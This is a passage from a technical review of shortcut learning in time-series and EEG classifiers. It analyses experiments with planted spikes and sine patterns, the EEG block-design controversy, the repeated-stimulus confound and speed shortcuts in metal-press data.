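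### When the intended feature is perfect

If the intended feature determines the label exactly, a cue can add no information, so the first cause disappears. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a shortcut can still arise, even in a linear model with fewer parameters than training examples. Their input is x = [Bz, y, δ], where y is the label, z is a cue that matches it with probability 0.9, B = 10 makes the cue large, and δ is 298 values of noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where z matched the label only 10% of the time.

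Puli and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy training continuing to enlarge the weights after it has separated the classes. The weights' direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all classifiers with a margin of at least 1 on every training example. Using only the perfect feature requires a weight of 1, which gives a sum of 1. Using only the cue requires a weight of 0.1, which gives a sum of 0.01, but this gets the exceptions wrong. The model can memorise an exception through its particular noise. With 300 noise values, memorising one exception adds about 4/300 = 0.013 to the sum, plus a little more to offset the effect on the other examples. When exceptions are few, combining the cue with memorised noise therefore gives a far smaller sum than the correct rule. However, the experiment had about 100 exceptions, and memorising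 each one separately would add about 1.3, more than the correct rule's sum of 1, so this simple calculation does not account for that result.

By their theorem, the cue contributes more than the perfect feature (B·w_z > w_y) when the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training set, the noise has many dimensions relative to the number k of exceptions, and B exceeds a constant times √(d/k). If the cue has no exceptions and we ignore the noise, the cue's and the perfect feature's contributions to the max-margin score are in the ratio B² to 1, so with B = 10 the cue supplies 99% of the score.

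This seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found that linear models are almost unbiased. But their inputs contain only the two features, with no separate noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions. Real recordings contain plenty of noise, so the setting of Puli and colleagues is more realistic in this respect.

They also disagree with Pezeshki and colleagues about why spectral decoupling works. In their linear example, an assumption of the starvation theory fails, yet spectral decoupling still removes the shortcut. They argue that it works by pushing all margins towards the same value, and that when there are more examples than parameters, only the perfect feature can make the margins equal. Three other loss functions built on this principle also helped. The tests on real data used photographs of birds and faces and a set of online comments.

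That argument relies on cross-entropy, and squared error can behave differently. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analysed linear regression with a cue that adds nothing once the intended signal is known. If there are enough examples for a unique solution and no penalty on the weights, the expected reliance on the cue is exactly zero. Adding a penalty creates reliance, and the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where more penalty means more reliance, so ordinary tuning can favour a shortcut. They measure a cue's simplicity by how much of its variance lies along a single direction, which makes a drift a simple cue. If a shift with standard deviation 0.5 moves all 100 points together, its variance along that direction is 100 × 0.25 = 25, compared with 1 for the noise. Bombari and Mondelli checked their results on artificial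 data and images.

### What carries over to one-dimensional signals

None of the four main accounts, by Shah, Pezeshki, Hermann, Puli and their colleagues, includes a test on recorded time series. The arguments about gradients and margins apply to any input, but which cues are easy depends on the network and on how the data were prepared.

Convolution followed by averaging, as in the FCN, weakens brief cues. In the worked example, if a network only averaged the series, the mean would be about −0.10 for negatives and 0.13 for positives, of which the spike of 3 contributes only 0.03. This network would still be 84% accurate if it were trained with the spike and tested without it. But a ReLU can preserve the cue when the spike is much larger than the noise. If a unit subtracts 4 from each value and outputs only what remains above zero, a spike of 10 leaves about 6, while fewer than one in 200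 series without a spike produces any output. The final layer can then amplify the average of these outputs.

A convolutional filter responds to a spike in the same way at every position except near the edges of the series. Networks usually pad both ends with zeros to keep the length constant. On a flat series at height c, the filter (−1, 2, −1) then gives c at the first step, where one neighbour is a padded zero, and 0 away from the ends. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) found that a small network could hardly recover position in images without such padding, and did better with more of it. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) also identifies padding and borders as the source of position information. Both papers tested only images, but the arithmetic is the same in one dimension. A spike planted at the start of a series may therefore be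 easier to learn than the same spike further in, so an experiment that uses only the first step could overstate the danger of spikes elsewhere.

Normalisation has mixed effects. Rescaling every sensor channel to the same standard deviation removes the advantage a channel gets from being recorded in smaller units. But normalising each series separately removes the constant offset that is the intended signal in the worked example, leaving the spike as the only difference between the classes. A large spike also raises the standard deviation of its series, so normalising shrinks the rest of that series. A network could then recognise the positive class from the reduced noise in any stretch without the spike.

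How easy a hum is to learn depends on its phase. A hum with the same phase in every positive series and an amplitude of 0.42 adds as much evidence as the spike of 3, because 100 × 0.42²/2 is about 9. But it raises the initial gradient at its crests by only about 0.11, compared with 0.75 for the spike. If the phase varies at random, the hum averages to zero at each time step and a linear classifier cannot use it, but a convolutional network can because a ReLU keeps the positive half of each wave and averaging adds these halves up.

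Many papers report that networks learn low frequencies before high ones, a tendency called spectral bias. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) demonstrates it by fitting a network to a one-dimensional function with several known frequencies. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) says it has been proved for very wide two-layer networks. *FreIE* (2025) also finds it in time-series models, including linear ones, so activation functions cannot be the whole cause.

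These results concern how rapidly the network's output varies as its input changes, so they do not imply that a slow drift is easier to learn than a fast hum. When the output is a curve over time, this rate of variation matches the frequency of the signal. But a classifier outputs a label, and "hum present" can be a simple function of the input however fast the hum is.

Experiments on image classification support this distinction. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues built four artificial datasets, each with one class that contained frequencies from a single band. The band ranged from the lowest to the highest across the datasets, and a ResNet learned that class first in all four. In a set of natural images, it quickly learned zebras, which have unusually strong middle and high frequencies. By contrast, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven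 Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks use low frequencies although the task depends on fine texture. If time-series classifiers behave the same way, they will first learn the frequency that most clearly separates the training classes, whether it comes from a drifting sensor or a nearby motor.

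## Experiments that plant a shortcut in the training data

If training also favours easy cues in recorded time series, adding such a cue to the training data should make a classifier do worse on unaltered series. To test this, researchers train one network on a dataset they assume to be free of shortcuts and another on the same dataset with a cue added, such as a spike in every series of one class. They then test both networks on the same unaltered test set. Only the training series differ, so if the second network does much worse, the alteration must be responsible.

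### A spike at the first time step

Ibarra and colleagues ran this experiment on the 40 UCR datasets that have two classes, up to about 1,000 training series and at most 1,000 time steps. They added a spike to the first value of every positive training series and left the negative training series and the test set unchanged. They then trained a ResNet18 classifier, a residual network with 18 layers, for up to 100 passes through the data.

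On GunPoint's 150 test series, accuracy fell from 90% (135 correct) to 49% (73 or 74 correct). A score of 90% on a test set of this size has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the choice of test series cannot explain a fall of 41 points. Ibarra and colleagues call the spike small but do not give its height. They also do not say how many networks they trained, so it is unclear how much the result varies with the random starting weights.

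The network trained without the spike was not strong. *The UCR Time Series Classification Archive* (Dau, Keogh and colleagues, 2018) lists an error of 0.0867 on GunPoint, or 91% accuracy, for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each test series the label of the most similar training series. The twelve methods in *TimEE* all reach at least 98.5%. A hundred passes may have been too few, given that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained the FCN for 2,000. A network that had learned the gestures better might have lost less accuracy to the spike, but the linear classifier in the worked example learned the intended signal in full and still failed.

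### What an accuracy of 49% means

A network that relies only on the spike will classify every test series as negative, because no test series has a spike. Its accuracy is the share of negative series in the test set. GunPoint has 100 series of each class, so if 26 or 27 of the 50 training series are negative, the test set has 74 or 73 negative series and always predicting negative scores 49%. With an even split, it would score 50%. The published figure is therefore within a few series of the score for always predicting negative.

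Random guessing would produce about the same figure, and so would a network that gets half of each class right. The number of correct answers in each class would show whether the network gave a constant answer, which would get every negative right and every positive wrong, but Ibarra and colleagues report only the overall accuracy. A constant answer still seems the most likely explanation, because the linear classifier gave one after training with a spike of 10.

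Overall accuracy can also hide complete reliance on a spike. If 90% of the test series are negative, a network that labels every series negative scores 90%, so the spike appears to have done little harm.

### Which datasets were affected

Ibarra and colleagues judged at least 24 of the 40 datasets to be clearly affected, based on training and test loss curves, but they give no numerical threshold. The 24 include heart traces, share prices, bone outlines, and spectrographs of coffee and ham, and their training sets range from 20 to 1,000 series. The effect is therefore not confined to one kind of data or to very small training sets, although eight of the 24 have fewer than 30 training series.

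One of those eight contains acceleration readings from a robot dog that walked on either cement or carpet. The spike planted at the start of every carpet recording imitated a sudden forward movement. The test loss kept improving until about the thirtieth training pass on the original data, but levelled off after about twenty passes when the spike was added.

Loss can rise without accuracy falling. If the probability of the correct class drops from 0.95 to 0.55, the loss for that series rises from 0.05 to 0.60, but the classification is still correct. Accuracy therefore did not necessarily fall on all 24 datasets. The article gives accuracies before and after only for GunPoint; the other accuracy curves are on a supporting web page.

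The paper does not list or discuss the 16 datasets that did not count as affected. The network may have ignored the spike on some of them, since averaging over the series weakens brief cues. On others, it may have learned the spike but also enough of the intended signal to keep its test loss low, or it may have performed so badly on the original data that the spike could hardly make it worse. The test loss may also have risen in both runs because the network was memorising a small training set, which would make any extra damage from the spike hard to see.

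A direct test would be to add the spike to negative test series and count how many predictions change to positive. A network that ignored the spike in training should mostly keep its predictions. Without such a test, the 16 datasets are weak evidence that networks can resist a point shortcut.

### Sine waves in one stretch or across the whole series

Kraus and colleagues planted a different pattern in each class instead of marking only one. They added it to every training series in the form

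s(t) = A · sin((2 + j)πt),

where A is the amplitude and j is the number of the class, starting from 0. In the interval version, the pattern replaces a stretch of m time steps. In the frequency version, they add it to the whole series, so the original values remain underneath.

In the formula as printed, t takes integer values from 0 to m, and the sine is zero at all of them, so Kraus and colleagues presumably rescaled t. If t runs from 0 to 1 over the length of the pattern, class 0 gets one full wave, class 1 gets one and a half, and class 2 gets two. The frequency version would then be a very slow wave, closer to a drift than to the hum of a motor.

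They worked with larger datasets than Ibarra's group. They selected the archive's univariate datasets with at least 1,000 training series, at least 100 time steps and fewer than ten classes. After they excluded simulated data and series with missing values or unequal lengths, four datasets remained. They tested the FCN and OFA ("One Fits All"), which adapts a pretrained language model to time series.

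The table shows balanced accuracy on unaltered test series, averaged over five runs. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the per-class accuracies, so a classifier that always predicts the same class scores 1/K on K classes, however uneven their sizes.

| Model | Pattern in training | Fault Detection A | FordA | FordB | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | None | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| FCN | Interval | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
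| FCN | Whole series | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| OFA | None | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| OFA | Interval | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| OFA | Whole series | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

Accuracy fell in all sixteen comparisons, while accuracy on the altered training data was between 0.98 and 1.00. The standard deviations over the five runs were at most 0.08, so most of the falls were far larger than the variation between runs. On Sleep, a dataset with five classes, the FCN's training accuracy rose from 0.68 without a pattern to 1.00 with the interval pattern. In practice, such a jump would be a warning sign only to someone who knew how difficult the task should be.

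With the interval pattern, OFA did no better on FordA than always predicting the same class, and hardly better on FordB and Sleep. Pretraining on text evidently did not stop it from relying on the pattern. It also lost more accuracy than the FCN on three of the four datasets. The FCN kept some of its accuracy on FordA and Fault Detection A, so it must have learned some of the intended signal as well as the pattern.

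Its score of 0.10 on Sleep is harder to interpret. With five classes, a constant answer or random guessing would score about 0.20, so the network did worse than chance. Perhaps ordinary stretches of some recordings resembled the pattern of another class. The score was again 0.10 when Kraus and colleagues planted the interval and frequency patterns together.

In forecasting, where a model predicts future values instead of a label, planting the correct answer in some of the training inputs also raised the test error of all three models on all three datasets. For one model on energy data, the mean squared error rose from 0.26 to 1.19.

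### When the network starts to rely on the cue

Ibarra and colleagues suggest that a spike can mislead a network during the first passes through the data. Kraus and colleagues ran an additional experiment in which one network seems to have been misled later. On Fault Detection A, they stopped training once performance on a validation set without the patterns stopped improving. The FCN trained with the interval pattern then reached 0.91 on the test set, compared with 0.74 after full training. It had evidently learned much of the intended signal by then, and further training made it worse on unaltered series.

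Stopping early helped OFA less, raising its accuracy from 0.53 to 0.67 with the interval pattern. It barely changed the FCN's accuracy with the frequency pattern (0.86 instead of 0.87). So whether a network learns the signal or the cue first seems to depend on both the network and the cue. Early stopping also requires validation series without the shortcut, which someone who hasn't detected the shortcut is unlikely to have.

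### Whether the cue itself causes the fall

Planting a shortcut gives stronger causal evidence than auditing existing recordings, because the experimenter knows exactly what changed. But altering the training set can reduce a network's accuracy for more than one reason. The interval pattern overwrites part of each training series, which removes any useful signal there. The test series also look different from all the training series, which could reduce accuracy even if the patterns were unrelated to the label.

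Neither group reports the obvious control, which is to plant the same patterns at random, without regard to class. The training series would look just as strange and lose just as much of their content, but the patterns would not predict the class. If accuracy still fell, shortcut learning could not be the reason.

Indirect evidence suggests that lost content was not the main problem in Kraus's experiments. OFA scored 0.87 on the original FordA data and 0.85 when trained on the altered series with a penalty for relying on the overwritten stretch. The original values were still missing under the penalty, so their loss can explain only a little of the fall to 0.50. Overwriting matters even less when the shortcut is a spike at a single point.

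*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) compares models trained on clean recordings with models trained on recordings that contain a spurious background sound, and tests each model on both kinds. Testing the clean-trained model on the altered recordings shows whether the added sound is disruptive in itself. Testing the other model on both kinds shows how much it gains from the sound and loses without it. The results pointed to shortcut learning for most of the target sounds but not for one pairing, of dog and clock, so a planted cue does not always become a shortcut.

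The spike and sine patterns also harm methods other than deep networks. Two normalised series of 150 steps with a correlation of 0.95 have a squared distance of 2 × 150 × (1 − 0.95) = 15. A spike of height 4 in one of them adds roughly 16 to the squared distance, more than doubling it. A nearest-neighbour classifier would therefore tend to match test series without the spike to negative training series.

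Kraus and colleagues observed a similar failure in a classifier based on shapelets, short stretches of curve that it compares with each series. On FordA, the interval pattern reduced the shapelet classifier's test accuracy from 0.89 to 0.72 and the FCN's from 0.91 to 0.71. These experiments show that deep networks are vulnerable to a planted cue, but not that they are more vulnerable than simpler methods.

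### Perfect cues and imperfect ones

In both groups' classification experiments, the cue appears in every training series of its class and in no series of another class. Real cues are often less consistent. For example, a technician might forget to switch off a device during most, but not all, recordings of one class. This inconsistency makes a large difference, as an extension of the worked example can show.

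Suppose an unmistakable spike appears in a share q of the positive training series and in none of the negative ones. By Bayes' rule, the absence of a spike multiplies the odds that a series is positive by 1 − q. The slight shift of all 100 points contributes log-odds with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 2 for positive series and −2 for negative ones. The best classifier for the training data therefore correctly classifies a share Φ((2 + ln(1 − q))/2) of the positive series without a spike and Φ((2 − ln(1 − q))/2) of the negative series. The results on a test set with equal classes and no spikes are as follows.

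| Positive training series with the spike | Positives correct | Negatives correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 50% | 74% | 91% | 83% |
| 90% | 44% | 98% | 71% |
| 99% | 10% | 100% | 55% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A spike in half of the positive series lowers overall accuracy by about one percentage point, and a spike in all of them lowers it by 34. Most of the drop comes from adding the spike to the last few series. A trained network may lose more accuracy than this if it favours the spike because it is easy to learn, but a spike in every positive series is still the extreme case. The drop on GunPoint is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a spike in 80% or 90% of the positive series.

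Neither group varied the share of series containing the cue, or the cue's height or position. Zero padding may also make a cue at the first time step unusually easy for the network to detect. Repeating the GunPoint experiment with spikes of several heights at several positions would be easy and would show how small a cue must be before the network stops using it.

Studies of text and sound have gone further. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), on text classifiers, sets the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label with an adjustable parameter. In its test set, the cue always points to the wrong label. This test is more sensitive than one that removes the cue. If a spike marks the positive class in training, a network that follows only the spike would score about 50% on balanced test data without spikes, but 0% if all the negative series and none of the positive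 ones had the spike.

*SpurAudio* (2026) varies the strength of a misleading background in sound classification from one or five labelled examples per class. Accuracy fell further the more often a test clip shared its background with examples of another class. A speech classifier in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) appears to have exploited coughs planted at random places, so the cue does not need a fixed position. Similar behaviour is reasonable to expect in sensor data, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

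### The assumption that the original data are clean

The baseline for the comparison may also be unsound, because the original training and test series may already share a shortcut. Planting a spike may then only replace one shortcut with another. Accuracy still falls, but the size of the fall no longer measures how much of the intended signal the network has failed to use.

This is a particular concern in the UCR archive. Zhang et al. (2025) found that classifiers that ignore the order of the time steps do well on some benchmark datasets, and that many of the series are unrealistically well aligned. When series are aligned, the value at one fixed time step can be informative in all of them. That value may be part of the intended signal or a product of how someone cut and aligned the recordings, and it is impossible to tell which from test accuracy. Good alignment also makes the archive a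 favourable setting for planting a spike that always occurs at the same step.

Planting a shortcut helps researchers develop detection methods because they know where the shortcut is and can check whether a method finds it, which is rarely possible with natural data. The results still depend on which cases are tested. Ibarra and colleagues evaluated their SAG score only on the 24 datasets where the spike had visibly affected the loss, so its detection rate does not cover networks that use a spike without an obvious effect on the loss.

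The figure of 24 out of 40 describes how often one network was visibly affected after researchers planted a perfect cue in its training data, not how common shortcuts are. Estimating how often sensors, clinics and factories produce such cues requires evidence from the recordings themselves.

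## Shortcuts found in real recordings

The best-documented accidental shortcut comes from EEG recordings of brain activity. A neural network was trained to recognise what people were looking at, but later experiments indicate that it had mostly learned to recognise when a recording was made. *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), by Concetto Spampinato and colleagues, reported that the network could tell from half a second of EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. Its accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The best earlier result the paper cited was 29%, on far fewer classes. Follow-up papers used the same approach to generate pictures of what people were supposedly seeing.

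### Forty classes in forty blocks

Six people looked at 2,000 photographs, 50 from each class, for half a second each, while 128 electrodes measured the voltage 1,000 times per second. All 50 photographs of a class appeared in a single 25-second block, with ten seconds of blank screen between blocks. Spampinato and colleagues used 80% of the photographs for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, so each block supplied about 40 training photographs and five test photographs. Nearly every test recording was made within a second of a training recording with the same label.

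EEG voltages drift over minutes, partly because the skin under the electrodes changes. In this design, a classifier can use the drift to identify the block, and therefore the class. Suppose the average level of one electrode rises by 1 unit from each block to the next, and single readings scatter around that level with a standard deviation of 0.3. Assigning a reading to the block with the nearest level fails only when the reading is more than 0.5 from its own block's level, so one reading from one electrode identifies the block about 90% of the time. Real drift goes both up and down, but the levels of 128 electrodes together can still distinguish each block.

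### What the tests by Li and colleagues rule out

In *Training on the test set?* (2018), Li, Johansen and colleagues reanalysed the published data and repeated the experiment with one volunteer. Their extended version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2020), used six volunteers and found the same broad pattern in all six. The accuracies below come from the 2018 version unless stated otherwise.

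They first reran the 2017 network on the original data and compared it with two other classifiers. The 2017 network, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) that reads the series step by step, scored 93.7%. A one-dimensional convolutional network scored 97.4%, and a support vector machine, here a linear classifier that treats every voltage as a separate number, scored 94.0%. The high accuracy therefore did not depend on the LSTM's design.

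Next they shortened the input to one voltage per electrode, taken at a random moment while the photograph was on the screen, and the LSTM still scored 92.9%. The brain takes hundreds of milliseconds to recognise an object, so a classifier that followed this process would need more than one moment of it. The test therefore rules out changes in the response over time as the main source of accuracy. The accuracy could still come from a steady state if looking at 50 dogs in a row produced a lasting pattern specific to dogs.

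When Li and colleagues trained classifiers on five people and tested them on the sixth, accuracy fell to between 1.8% and 4.2%, depending on the classifier and the input. This is limited evidence of a shortcut, because EEG differs so much between people that a genuine response to dogs might not carry over to a new person either.

The new recordings separate what the photographs show from when the volunteer saw them. In one recording, the volunteer saw the photographs in the original blocks. In another, the same 2,000 photographs came in random order, still in groups of 50 with a blank screen after each group. Li and colleagues labelled this second recording twice, once with the class of each photograph and once with the number of its group. The group number is unrelated to what the photograph shows, and because there were 40 groups, chance is again 2.5%.

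| Order of photographs | Label | Frequencies kept | LSTM | Nearest neighbour | Support vector machine | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By class | Class | Nearly all | 63.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Random | Class | Nearly all | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Random | Group number | Nearly all | 76.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 95.4% |
| By class | Class | 14–71 Hz | 22.4% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 60.5% |
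| Random | Class | 14–71 Hz | 2.9% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Random | Group number | 14–71 Hz | 9.2% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 47.7% |

When the photographs were shown in random order, no classifier could recognise their class. When the same recording was labelled by group number instead, accuracy rose to nearly 100% for three of the four classifiers. This is the most informative of the tests because the intended signal could not help the classifiers, so it shows that time alone is enough to produce results like those of 2017.

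Li and colleagues also passed the original data through a high-pass filter, which removes slow changes. The accuracy of the LSTM fell from about 93% to 32% when the filter removed everything below 14 Hz, and to 30% with a cut-off of 5 Hz, so most of the accuracy had come from slow components. The last row of the table is evidence against attributing the remaining 30%, which is still twelve times the chance level, to the photographs. After filtering, the convolutional network still identified the group number in 47.7% of cases. The filter removes slow changes in voltage, but slow changes in the strength of fast activity remain. If a muscle in the forehead gradually tenses, for example, the fast part of the signal grows stronger from block to block.

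Another test examined whether the classifier could be using a personal response to each class. In the 2020 version, one volunteer sat through the blocks three times, twice with the classes in the same order and once in a different order. Training on one run and testing on another with the same order gave much lower accuracy than testing within a run, but still above chance if the data were unfiltered. With a different order, accuracy fell to chance. The person, the classes and the block design were unchanged, so a stable personal response to a class should still have been detectable, at least if it was strong. The results also mean that a separate test recording isn't enough when both recordings follow the same schedule, because part of the drift repeats.

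The 2017 article also described an image classifier meant to benefit from the brain data, which relied on a system trained to translate photographs into the LSTM's encoding of the EEG. Li and colleagues showed that good performance on this task needed no information from the brain. They replaced the encodings with random codes, constrained only so that photographs of the same class had similar codes. On a different collection of photographs with 30 classes, a classifier built on these random codes was 95.9% accurate, compared with 94.9% for one that used the output of the underlying image network directly.

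### The reply from Palazzo and colleagues

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, accept that slow drift inflated the original figure of 82.9%. The 2017 article described a 14 to 71 Hz filter, but the analysis had used unfiltered data. The two sides still disagree about what remains after filtering. When Palazzo and colleagues kept only frequencies from 55 to 95 Hz, the LSTM scored 21.8% and their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, scored 48.8%. They attribute this accuracy mainly to the photographs.

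Palazzo and colleagues blame the results of Li and colleagues on long sessions. The original volunteers saw the 40 blocks in four sessions of roughly four to six minutes, with time to rest in between. Li's volunteers saw them in one session of more than 23 minutes, with no reported break. Palazzo and colleagues argue that people stop attending to the photographs after several minutes, so their visual responses fade and the classifier can use only drift.

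To test this, they recorded six people who saw 1,000 photographs in random order in a session of about eleven and a half minutes. Accuracy was at chance when the label was the class, and when the label was the group number it was between 5.1% and 11.4%, far below Li's figures. They also applied their trained networks to the blank screens between the original blocks. If drift were driving the classification, the networks should assign each blank screen to the class shown just before or just after it. The networks scored between 3.8% and 9.1%, where chance is 5% because two of the 40 possible answers count as correct.

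Palazzo and colleagues say they could reproduce Li's results only by deliberately contaminating their own data. They applied the filter across the electrodes instead of over time, which turned each recording into a nearly regular pattern. The convolutional network then identified the group number in 47.2% of cases when they trained and tested it on each person separately. However, the same network had already reached 19.6% on their data before the contamination, so they had found the same effect on a smaller scale.

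Their article compares 19.6% with 2.5%, the chance level for 40 classes, but chance is 5% here because 1,000 photographs in groups of 50 make 20 groups. The result is therefore about 15 percentage points above chance instead of 17, which helps their case slightly but is still too large a difference to call negligible.

Two of their other arguments are less convincing. They consider drift unlikely to affect the 55 to 95 Hz band because activity there changes so quickly. But the strength of fast activity can change slowly, and even in this band one of their networks identified the group number in 11.4% of cases. They also argue that training on all six people together, as in the original study, makes it harder for a network to exploit any one person's drift. But they cite research that identified people from their EEG with 95% to 100% accuracy. A network that recognises the person can learn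 a separate drift for each person, and with the contaminated data EEG-ChannelNet did better on the pooled recordings (91.6%) than on individual people (80.3%).

The breaks may also have introduced a cue that identifies the session. Each of the four original sessions contained ten classes, so a network that recognised the session and then guessed among its classes would be right 10% of the time, four times the chance level. The random-order recording could not reveal such a cue because it took place in a single session. The blank screens could, because the same network would assign 20% of them to a neighbouring class. The measured rate was at most 9.1%, which is evidence against a strong session cue if the networks respond to blank screens as they do to photographs. This is uncertain because the training data contained no blank screens.

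Their criticism of the random order is stronger. The photographs changed every half second without a pause, so the response to one could overlap with the response to the next. Seeing 50 dogs in a row may also make a person think about dogs in a way that seeing one dog among other objects does not. A classifier that fails to recognise the class in a fast random sequence might therefore still succeed with a slower one.

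### Forty thousand photographs in random order

In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2021), Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues tried a slower sequence on a much larger scale. One man looked at 40,000 photographs, 1,000 from each of 40 classes, over ten sessions of about six hours each, including preparation and breaks. Each photograph appeared for two seconds, followed by one second of blank screen. Every run of 400 photographs contained ten from each class in random order, so the time of a recording carried no information about its class. The average response to a new photograph was clearly visible in all 100 runs, which suggests that he was looking at the screen.

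The best of eight classifiers, a small convolutional network called EEGNet, was 7.0% accurate. It gave about 2,800 correct answers, too many to explain by chance, since guessing would give 1,000. The convolutional network from Li's study reached 5.1% and the support vector machine 5.0%. The other five scored between 2.1% and 2.5%, including the LSTM from 2017 and EEG-ChannelNet, which had reached 48.8% on the filtered block data. More data of the same kind seemed unlikely to change much, since EEGNet had already reached 7.4% with half of the photographs.

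The study addresses some of the objections. The pauses reduce the overlap between responses, and the man usually rested after about three runs. But each run lasted 20 minutes and the pauses were all the same length, whereas Palazzo and colleagues had called for shorter runs and random pauses. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers "couldn't have done" what they claimed, but tests of eight classifiers on one volunteer are too little evidence for that. Their result does show that a brief EEG recording contains some information about the class of a photograph and that standard classifiers recover very little of it.

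EEGNet was only 3.8% accurate with 100 photographs per class, and the earlier random-order recordings had 50 or fewer per class and person. One would therefore expect chance accuracy in those recordings even if they contained a weak signal, so that result does not show that the signal is absent.

On balance, the evidence favours Li and colleagues on the main point. Both sides accept that the original accuracy was inflated, and accuracy has come near 50% only when the test and training recordings were from the same blocks. It is still uncertain how much of that 50% comes from the photographs. An experiment could measure this directly by showing each class in several short blocks, in a different order each time, and testing the network on blocks left out of training. In the closest attempt, Li and colleagues recorded a volunteer with two orders and found accuracy at chance, but that was one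 person in long sessions.

### When the same pictures return in the test set

Showing pictures in random order does not prevent shortcut learning if the same pictures appear in both training and testing. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examined a public Stanford University dataset in which ten people each saw 72 pictures 72 times. The pictures belong to six categories of twelve, so chance accuracy is 16.7%. Most researchers who used the dataset split the recordings at random into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth. With this split, about 65 of a person's 72 responses to each picture are used for training and about seven for testing.

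Two responses to the same picture resemble each other, partly because the brightness, size and contrast are the same each time. A network can learn to recognise the response to a particular picture and link it to that picture's category. It then does well on new recordings of pictures used in training but may do worse on new pictures. This shortcut can arise without drift or equipment faults because the cue is in the response itself.

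To measure the effect, Kilgallen and colleagues tested each trained model on new recordings of responses to pictures from the training set and on recordings of responses to pictures not in that set. Because both tests used the same trained model, differences between training runs could not affect the comparison. They repeated this with the models from seven papers and estimated that the published procedure had overstated accuracy by 4.46% to 7.42%, presumably in percentage points.

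The overestimate was larger for models that seemed better, growing by 0.26 points for every point of accuracy on familiar pictures. A network that appears to lead another by 10 points would then lead by about 7.4 points on new pictures. Kilgallen and colleagues also write that all the advances of the six later papers over the original study appear to disappear on new pictures. The 0.26-point trend would remove only about a quarter of a lead, so this stronger claim must depend on how the individual models performed. The mistake also distorted the comparison between categories, as those that seemed easier to recognise on familiar pictures tended to be harder on new ones.

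Kilgallen and colleagues then replaced the six categories with made-up ones, grouping pictures that had nothing meaningful in common. Every model could still predict these labels for familiar pictures. This requires little recognition. If a model identifies the exact picture in 10% of cases and guesses in the rest, it assigns the right made-up category in 10% + 90%/6 = 25% of cases, well above the 16.7% expected by chance. Better-than-chance accuracy on familiar pictures is therefore no evidence that a category exists in the brain, or that it exists at all. They point out that the same procedure could appear to support extrasensory perception.

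The article's abstract gives the number of affected papers as 16, but in the main text Kilgallen and colleagues report confounded analyses in 18 of 19 papers and could not determine the procedure used in the remaining one. The difference probably comes from two papers that share the same authors, used only twelve responses per picture, and included checks on other datasets. Kilgallen and colleagues expect the problem to affect these two substantially less. On this reading, 18 papers used the flawed procedure, and it probably affected 16 of them fully.

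The overestimates are small compared with the fall from 93% to 30% in the block-design data, and the models could still recognise new pictures to some extent. A flaw of this size is easier to miss because an extra 5 points does not make a result look implausible. It can still change which of several networks looks best, and most of the later papers on the dataset proposed new networks. Several other EEG collections also contain repeated pictures, including THINGS-EEG, THINGS-EEG2 and Alljoined1. A study that uses one of them has the same problem if any picture appears in both its training and test sets.

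### Production speed in a metal press

In both EEG cases, the shortcut came from the experiment's design. An ordinary machine setting in a factory can also create a shortcut, as the speed of the metal press did for Kraus and colleagues. Their dataset, P2S (Production Press Sensor Data), contains curves of several thousand time steps, recorded at speeds such as 80 and 225 strokes per minute. Speed changes the friction and forces in the press, so two normal runs at different speeds can look quite different.

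A specialist in metal forming marked the regions of the curve that are especially sensitive to speed. When the convolutional network was trained on data in which normal and defective runs never shared a speed, its test accuracy was 0.66, compared with 0.95 when the speeds were matched. Such a training set could easily arise in practice, for instance if an engineer collected the defective examples during one slow shift.

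The comparison is informative because the two training sets differ by design in how speed relates to the label. But a network that has never seen a normal run at 225 strokes per minute may also misjudge one because it is unfamiliar, rather than because the network has learned that this speed means "defective". The errors would help to distinguish these explanations. If speed is the shortcut, the network should mostly call normal runs defective at the speeds where it saw only defective runs in training, and call defective runs normal at the other speeds. If the curves are only unfamiliar, the errors need not follow this pattern.

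The size of the gap also suggests that the network learned something about defects. A classifier that looked only at speed would score 0.50, not 0.66, on test data where both classes have the same mix of speeds. The specialist's marks make the dataset useful for testing repairs as well as showing the problem. Kraus and colleagues describe P2S as the first time-series dataset with explicitly annotated shortcuts.

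The shortcut in P2S is partly accidental and partly planted. Machine speed naturally affects the curves, but Kraus and colleagues knew this and chose training runs that turned the effect into a shortcut. The dataset shows that an ordinary machine setting can mislead a network, but not how often factories happen to collect data with such a shortcut.

### How often such shortcuts occur

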